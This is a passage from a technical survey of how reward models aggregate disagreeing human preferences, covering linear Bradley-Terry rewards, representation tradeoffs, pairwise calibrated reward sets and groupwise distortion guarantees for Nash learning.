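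Changing the data helps more. They show that, under further assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. Because such data is symmetric, each voter moves the estimate directly towards their own weights, making the result a positively weighted sum, as in Aouad and colleagues' normal case. However, consistent majorities can still lose, and real responses won't be spread so evenly, so a developer would have to select or reweight the comparisons.

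Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data and relax the reward instead. A linear reward based only on length can score longer answers higher or shorter ones higher, but it can't score medium-length answers highest, even if every rater prefers them. They add a separate correction to each response's score and use linear programming to find the smallest total correction that makes the scores match unanimous and consistent majority preferences. The corrections don't extend to new responses, so a second version also penalises mistakes in the linear part, which a developer can deploy. On a dataset of human deliberation, this reduced violations by 16% compared with ordinary linear Bradley-Terry training.

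Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that giving the reward model a richer representation of each response trades one kind of error for another. They divide the reward's excess loss into two parts: information lost because the representation treats different responses as identical, and disagreement in the pooled choices that no single score can express.

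In the paper's example, three responses form a circle in which each beats the next in two comparisons out of three. A coarse representation can't tell two of them apart, so it loses information about that pair. A fine one distinguishes all three, but no scores can match the win rates, because each response would have to score ln 2 higher than the next, and the gaps around the circle must add up to zero. In both cases, the best reward gives all three responses the same score, so the total loss is the same even though its cause differs.

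Dong and colleagues conclude that the richest representation can be worse than a moderate one. In their experiments on jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total loss was often lowest at an intermediate size. The division into two parts doesn't by itself imply their conclusion. If nothing restricts how the model turns its representation into a score, a richer representation can always reproduce the scores of a coarser one, so the best achievable loss can't rise. An intermediate optimum must come from limited data, imperfect training or restrictions on the reward.

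### Several rewards from one pool

A developer can keep some of the raters' disagreement without knowing who made which comparison. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues fit a weighted set of reward functions to pooled data (*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, 2025). The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that favour one response matches the share of raters who prefer it. If the three raters chose without noise, equal weights on functions with k = 1, 2 and 9 would be calibrated. For example, one of the three functions would favour a 500-word correction, as one of the three raters does.

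A small set of reward functions is often enough. If a developer could draw 25 functions at random from those of a large population, the expected squared error would be at most 0.01, or a typical error of 10 percentage points. Finding a perfectly calibrated set is computationally intractable in general, so Halpern and colleagues add functions one at a time, training each on the remaining error. Their sets matched the raters' split more closely than the best possible single reward function did. A developer can train a model on each function, then show users several answers, let them choose a model, or pick a model at random for each request.

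These functions don't correspond to real groups of raters, because many different populations produce the same shares. The method also assumes that each rater has a fixed preference on every pair, so it treats noise in a rater's answers as disagreement between raters. For example, a single rater with k = 2 and s = 1 who answers each offer independently accepts a 100-word correction 73% of the time and a 300-word one 27% of the time. A calibrated set would give 27% of its weight to rates below 100 words and 27% to rates above 300, although the rater has only one rate. For the three raters with s = 1, the median rate in the set would be 266 words, the same as the pooled indifference point.

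If the developer knows something about each user, it can also give different users different answers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance. The groups may overlap, so one person may be a student, a nurse and a beginner but still gets only one lottery over responses. Training a separate lottery for every combination of groups would leave little data for each, since 20 groups allow about a million combinations. The paper's algorithm instead keeps a lottery for each group, combines those that apply to the current user, and updates them all from that user's single comparison.

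With enough data, no fixed lottery has a noticeable advantage over the resulting policy in any group. If users also follow the Bradley-Terry model with a common β, every group's distortion is at most the bound of Gölz and colleagues. The amount of data needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is larger for small groups.

The bound is much lower for a group whose members agree. If nearly all of them have the same favourite response, and the limit on movement from the starting model allows it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person and measured the results on ratings they had held back. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If group membership is unrelated to what people want, no algorithm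 can improve on the general bound, which is 2.53 at β = 5.
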